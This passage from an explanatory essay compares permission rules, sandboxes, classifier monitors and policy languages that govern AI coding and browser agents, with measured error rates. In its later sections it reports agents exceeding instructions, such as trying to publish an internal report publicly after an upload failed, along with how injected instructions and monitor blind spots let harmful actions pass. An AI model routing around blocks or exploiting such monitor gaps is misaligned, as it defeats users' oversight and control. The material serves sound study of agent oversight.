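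Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and Anthropic specifies that the first match decides the outcome, however narrow the other rules are. If the user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, she can't add an allow rule to permit listing files. This order resolves the kind of conflict that could arise among SRI's autonomy rules once they could grant freedom as well as restrict it. If one rule requires a prompt for a class of actions and another allows some of them without asking, the agent asks. To make an exception, the user has to rewrite the broader rule.

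The software around the model enforces these rules. Instructions in the user's message or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, influence what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code permits. The user can add or remove a rule while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call.

She can also create rules by answering prompts. Besides "yes" and "no", many prompts include an option to approve the action and not be asked about similar ones. For a shell command, Claude Code saves this answer as an allow rule for future sessions in the same project. SRI's users had to think of their rules in advance, whereas this user creates one with a real case in front of her, but also while the prompt is holding up her work.

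On top of the rules, she can choose a permission mode:

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder without asking |
| Plan | Investigates and proposes a plan, then waits for approval before editing |
| Auto | Acts without routine prompts while a second model reviews its actions |
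| Don't ask | Does only what needs no approval or has it already |
| Bypass permissions | Skips nearly all prompts and checks |

Claude Code's modes resemble the fixed levels of autonomy that Myers and Morley found too coarse. Claude Code combines these modes with rules. A deny rule applies in every mode, and an ask rule produces a prompt even in auto mode.

### Approval by a second model

Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic. When the agent requests an action in this mode, Claude Code takes the following steps:

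1. It applies any matching allow, ask or deny rule.
2. If no rule settles the matter, it lets most read-only actions and edits in the project folder go ahead.
3. It sends most other actions to a classifier, which is a separate language model that allows or blocks each one.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The classifier looks for actions that go beyond the user's request, destroy data or send it somewhere she has not approved. It reads her messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and that tool results may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier has some of the independence of KAoS's guards, which checked agents from outside,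 but it also uses the user's messages to judge the agent's actions.

The classifier interprets the user's instructions narrowly. A request to "clean up my branches", which are parallel versions of a project, does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. If the user tells the agent to wait for her review before publishing anything, the classifier blocks publication until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the review has taken place. An approval has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and it normally covers that action only once.

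A restriction stated this way is less durable than a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, but Claude Code shortens long conversations and may remove the message containing the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. SRI treated permission and consultation separately. A user might be happy to let the agent run commands unattended but still want to choose between two designs. In auto mode, she has to ask explicitly to be consulted.

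### Sandboxing and approval in Codex

The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control over its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. By default, the operating system lets commands write only in the project folder and blocks their network access. The agent works freely within these limits and asks before going beyond them.

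OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under "on-request", the agent asks for approval when it needs to leave the sandbox. Under "untrusted", it also asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "never", it doesn't ask, but a sandbox can still confine it.

A sandbox does not depend on anyone describing an action correctly. The operating system blocks any command that would write outside the project folder, whatever the command is for. This works for limits on files and networks, but not for the five o'clock rule, because adding a meeting at noon requires the same calendar access as adding one at 5:30.

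For connectors, Codex therefore relies on labels in the tools' descriptions. It can ask for approval when a tool is labeled as having side effects, and it always asks when a tool is labeled as destructive. These labels serve a similar purpose to the features that SRI's developers attached to plans, and they also depend on somebody attaching the right ones.

In Codex, the user can also send approval requests to a reviewer agent. The reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. If it fails or runs out of time, the action does not go ahead. By contrast, Friday, the Electric Elves agent, cancelled a research meeting when its five-minute time limit expired.

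### Browser agents and shared plans

A browser agent clicks and types on websites designed for people. A click may open a menu or buy a ticket, and the website doesn't provide a label that the agent's software could use to distinguish the two beforehand.

One approach is to control where the agent goes. According to OpenAI, a visit to a new website can trigger a review in Codex, while requests to operate other apps on the user's computer still go to the user. In auto mode, Claude's browser extension may open an address the user has named, but the classifier blocks actions that could send page content or login details to another site. These checks protect data, but the software has to judge what a click will do to protect the user from an unwanted purchase.

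*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that decides in two stages whether to ask the user before acting. Its developers first mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent asks before actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling. If an action is possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model assesses the particular case and decides whether to ask. If the user has made a list of allowed sites, the agent also needs approval to visit any site outside it.

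Before acting, Magentic-UI drafts a plan as a series of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for a different plan or accept it. In one example, she asks the agent to buy a charger for her Surface laptop, and it plans to look on Amazon. She knows that Microsoft sells the official charger only on its own site, so she changes the step. SRI's user could have written a strategy preference about where to buy chargers, but only if she had foreseen the problem, whereas Magentic-UI's user can respond to the plan she sees.

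If the plan stops working, the agent proposes another and needs the user's approval again. This lets the user choose between plans, a decision that SRI's formal consultation requirements left out. But a step such as "book the shuttle" leaves many details open, so approving the plan does not mean approving everything the agent will do under it.

Magentic-UI can also hand steps to the user. It is instructed to ask her when the task needs clarifying, or when it is stuck and its other agents cannot make progress. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 tasks with a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about each task. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, but asked for help in only 10%. Its questions explain only part of the gain, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

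Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each. Six thought the agent should not have needed approval to put an item in a shopping basket, but participants wanted to approve payments, e-mails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving and refusing, which TIGER's user also lacked in the bridge survey example.

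### A policy language for tool calls

SRI's formal rules have their closest current relative in Progent, a research system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*. A Progent rule has this form:

effect tool when {conditions}, fallback

A rule's effect is to allow or forbid a tool call, and its conditions test the tool's arguments. If Progent blocks the call, the rule's fallback can end the agent's run, refer the decision to the user, or send the agent an error message. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither, which reverses SRI's permissive default.

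Few users would write such rules for every task, so a language model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This could let an attacker widen the policy by planting instructions in an e-mail. To prevent that, Progent compares the set of calls the old policy allows, A(P), with the set the new one allows, A(P′). If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement.

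In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks her agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The tasks require reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. Both actions need new permissions, which require approval. When the agent looks up the user's own Slack name, Progent restricts posts to that name without asking for approval. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this deceives the model that drafts policies, sending e-mail would need a new permission and therefore approval.

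Progent lets the software narrow the agent's permissions but requires approval to widen them. It therefore falls between Myers and Morley's scheme, in which only the user adjusts autonomy, and Falcone and Castelfranchi's broader view.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of permissions, so these results did not depend on human vigilance. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

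*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that the automatic version still relies on a language model to ignore malicious instructions. The solver reduces this reliance, but a person who approves a bad expansion removes the protection. Progent also cannot prevent harm from calls the task requires. If the agent may buy any laptop under $1,000, an attacker can still persuade it to buy a poor one.

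### SRI's mechanisms and their counterparts

The documented origins of these systems are outside SRI's work, so the parallels in the table are only resemblances. Mozannar and colleagues adapted an earlier team of agents from Microsoft, and Progent applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

| | SRI's agents | Claude Code | Codex | Magentic-UI | Progent |
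|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Covers a described class of actions | Ask rule for a tool or command | Approval to leave the sandbox | Approval of irreversible actions | Forbid rule that refers the call to the user |
| Consultation | User fills in a variable | Agent asks when it is unsure | Agent may stop and ask after a refusal | User edits the plan and answers questions | None in the rules |
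| Strategy preference | Weighted rules that rank plans | Plain-language instructions | Plain-language instructions | Edited or saved plans | Limits on tools and arguments |
| Default without a rule | Acts alone on delegated tasks | Asks, or a second model decides, depending on the mode | Acts alone inside the sandbox | Depends on the type of action | Blocks the call |
| Place of enforcement | The agent's own interpreter | Software around the model | Operating system and software around the model | Software around the models | Separate check between agent and tools |
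| Effect of refusal | Agent tries its next plan | Agent stops, or looks for a safer way | Agent looks for a safer way, or stops | User can change the plan or take over | Agent gets an error message and tries another call |

The consultation requirement has the weakest counterparts in current agents. A user can tell any of these agents in plain language to let her choose her flights, but rules about tool calls cannot enforce this, because the agent has already chosen a flight by the time it makes the call to book it.

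In practice, the model mostly decides when to consult the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 Claude Code turns, each a stretch of work between two user messages. The most common reason Claude stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These are encouraging signs that the model notices when a decision is open, although Anthropic cautions that it may be asking at the wrong moments.

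### The five o'clock rule in three forms

Suppose an assistant has one tool for adding calendar events and another for sending e-mail. Its user wants it to obey the rule "Obtain permission before scheduling any meetings after 5:00."

As an SRI permission requirement, the rule could have an agent context that always applies and this activity specification:

⟨{Schedule}, ∅, {Start}, Start ≥ 17:00⟩

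It covers any plan that has the feature Schedule and a start time of five or later. The feature and role names are invented, since they would depend on the library.

As a tool-call rule, it is easiest to write in Progent's language. If the calendar tool gives times in minutes after midnight, five o'clock is 1,020:

forbid create_event when {not (start < 1020)}, fallback request user inspection

The user also needs an allow rule for the calendar tool, or Progent will block her daytime meetings too. In Claude Code, an ask rule in the settings can cover the calendar connector's tool as a whole but cannot test the time of a meeting. She would need a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before a tool call, which could read the start time and force an approval prompt.

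The third form is the sentence itself, which she types into the conversation or saves with her standing instructions.

| Form of the rule | Meeting from 4:30 to 5:30 | E-mail agreeing to meet at 5:30 |
|---|---|---|
| SRI rule | Does not ask | Asks if the reply plan has the feature Schedule |
| Tool-call rule | Does not ask | Does not ask |
| Plain-language instruction | Probably depends on how the model reads "after 5:00" | Likely to ask, without a guarantee |

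The first two forms allow the 4:30 meeting because they check its start time. They would catch it if they checked its end time. Whoever translates the sentence has to choose between the two, perhaps unknowingly, but the agent then treats every such meeting the same way.

A language model can interpret the sentence in light of why the user wrote it. It may infer that she wants to leave at five and ask her about the meeting, or it may take her words literally and book it. It could also ask on Monday and book on Thursday. But she can correct it by adding "including meetings that run past five", without knowing what a role or an argument is.

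The harder case is the e-mail, in which a colleague suggests meeting at 5:30 and the assistant replies that this is fine. In an SRI system, the reply would come from a plan for answering meeting requests, and the plan's developers would know that it can commit the user to a time. If they gave the plan the right feature and role, the assistant would ask before replying.

The tool-call rule applies to the calendar tool, which the assistant has not yet used. When the assistant later adds the meeting to the calendar, the user is asked to approve an appointment it has already accepted for her by e-mail. She could require approval for all e-mail, but then she would have to approve even routine replies. A rule that searched the text for times would be unreliable, because people agree to meetings in too many ways.

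Plain language works best here, since a model that has read both messages can classify the reply as committing the user. But this is hard to check in auto mode, because Claude Code's classifier would receive the reply but not the colleague's message, which reached the agent as a tool result. If the reply is only "Yes, that works for me", the classifier cannot link it to 5:30. Anthropic accepts this kind of loss to keep hostile text away from the classifier.

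A careful user would therefore use both a plain-language instruction and a rule on the calendar tool. The instruction covers cases that need interpretation, and the rule ensures that she at least hears about an evening meeting before it appears in her calendar.

### Acting without a tagged plan library

The e-mail is difficult because a tool call contains so little information about its purpose. TIGER's plan for abandoning a survey had a feature that identified its purpose, but an agent makes the same call to send an e-mail whether it is accepting a meeting, resigning from a job or thanking somebody for lunch. Applying a rule about purposes therefore requires a way to infer them, which in current systems means another language model.

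Current agents also have an open-ended range of possible actions. SRI's developers could check the features of each of TIGER's task-management plans, but nobody can check every possible action of an agent that writes its own commands. Anthropic warns that a rule about a command covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. It directs users who need a firm limit on file or network access to the sandbox, which restricts what commands can do.

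In return, the user can ask for tasks that no developer prepared for. A language-model agent can act on "see if the hotel has a meeting room instead" even though no developer has written a plan for hotels.

Current agents' explanations are less dependable than PExA's. When a PExA user asked why a task was delayed, the assistant answered from a record of its goals and procedures. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces other text, and the explanation may be a rationalisation. Anthropic found that its classifier was worse at catching unauthorised actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, so users also have reason not to rely on the agent's account.

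### After a refusal

When a user refused permission for a plan, TIGER's agents moved to their next-ranked plan, even if it had much the same effect. Developers of current AI agents handle refusals in several ways.

Progent's default response to a blocked call is close to TIGER's. It tells the agent why it blocked the call, then asks the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. The new attempt must also pass the policy, but this check doesn't account for any reasons behind the policy that its author left out of the conditions.

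If a user refuses a request from Claude Code without comment, it normally stops working and waits for her. If she adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues. TIGER lacked such a reason. A comment like "the crew needs these results today" would rule out transferring the survey as well as abandoning it.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent continues, with instructions to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex works similarly. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that, in use inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals, and that repeated refusals end the run.

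An instruction not to route around the block would stop the truck from transferring the bridge survey in order to leave anyway. The truck would then not help with the emergency, which is what the user chose when she refused. Under TIGER's procedure, the agent treats her refusal as an objection to one method, whereas under Anthropic's instruction it would respect the boundary in good faith.

It can be hard to tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier was right to block this, because the user presumably wanted the report kept inside the company. If Claude had tried a second internal drive, most people would have called it resourceful. Both alternatives complete the task by another route, so telling them apart requires knowing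 the reason for the restriction.

Stopping at every refusal would also end tasks unnecessarily when the refusal is a mistake. Anthropic estimates that its classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions. An agent that takes several hundred actions would probably meet at least one such block, and if each one ended the task, few long tasks would finish. This is a reason to let the agent continue after an automatic refusal. The reason is weaker when a person has refused, because she can say what she would accept.

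### How often users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

Most of the actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people who face too many prompts stop reading them. It notes as evidence that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. People may well find a plan easier to judge than a command, but they also reject plans as a normal part of revising them, so the two rates reflect more than how carefully people review.

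Users themselves also reduce the number of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one rule allowing commands, and most of them had a rule broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff. Prompting users too often may therefore lead to less oversight than prompting them rarely.

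#### Changes with experience

Anthropic's February study measured how supervision varied with experience among people who had joined Claude Code since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users.

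Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, much like the manager in Myers and Morley's comparison.

The figures fit this account but do not establish it. The most common reason users interrupted was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption data cannot include mistakes that users missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten.

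A broader sample in the same study covered 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer had further checks.

#### Whether people catch dangerous actions

In an experiment reported in August, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

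This is the strongest evidence so far that approval prompts can fail as a safeguard. SRI's permission requirements assumed that the user would consider each request, but SRI never measured whether users did. The effect may be smaller in ordinary work, because the testers had no project or data of their own to lose, and people whose own files are at risk have more reason to read each command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

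### How often automatic approval errs

The classifier can err by allowing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's engineers measured both in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions | 52 | Wrongly allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Wrongly allowed 5.7% |

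The 17% represents about nine actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but it is still the most informative figure because these were real cases. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user as having consented. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

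OpenAI's reviewer makes errors at a roughly similar rate. On artificial test cases, it caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's instructions and 99.3% of three serious kinds of attack through planted text. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which it could be misled, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. In an illustrative sample from inside the company, Codex took 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

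Anthropic arranged for outside organisations to test auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No runs succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

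Independent evidence on how people supervise these agents is scarcer. The company that built the Magentic-UI prototype tested it with twelve participants. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* studies supervision by combining usage data from Claude Code with records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run studies on its usage data. Outside access to this data matters because Anthropic's figures on approvals also support its decision to make auto mode the default.

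Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes more sense if people read rare prompts more carefully than routine ones. A user can make prompts rare by running auto mode with an ask rule for the few actions she cares about, much as TIGER's user required permission only for important surveys. Anthropic's experiment put its dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well people would do if the agent asked them only once or twice a day.
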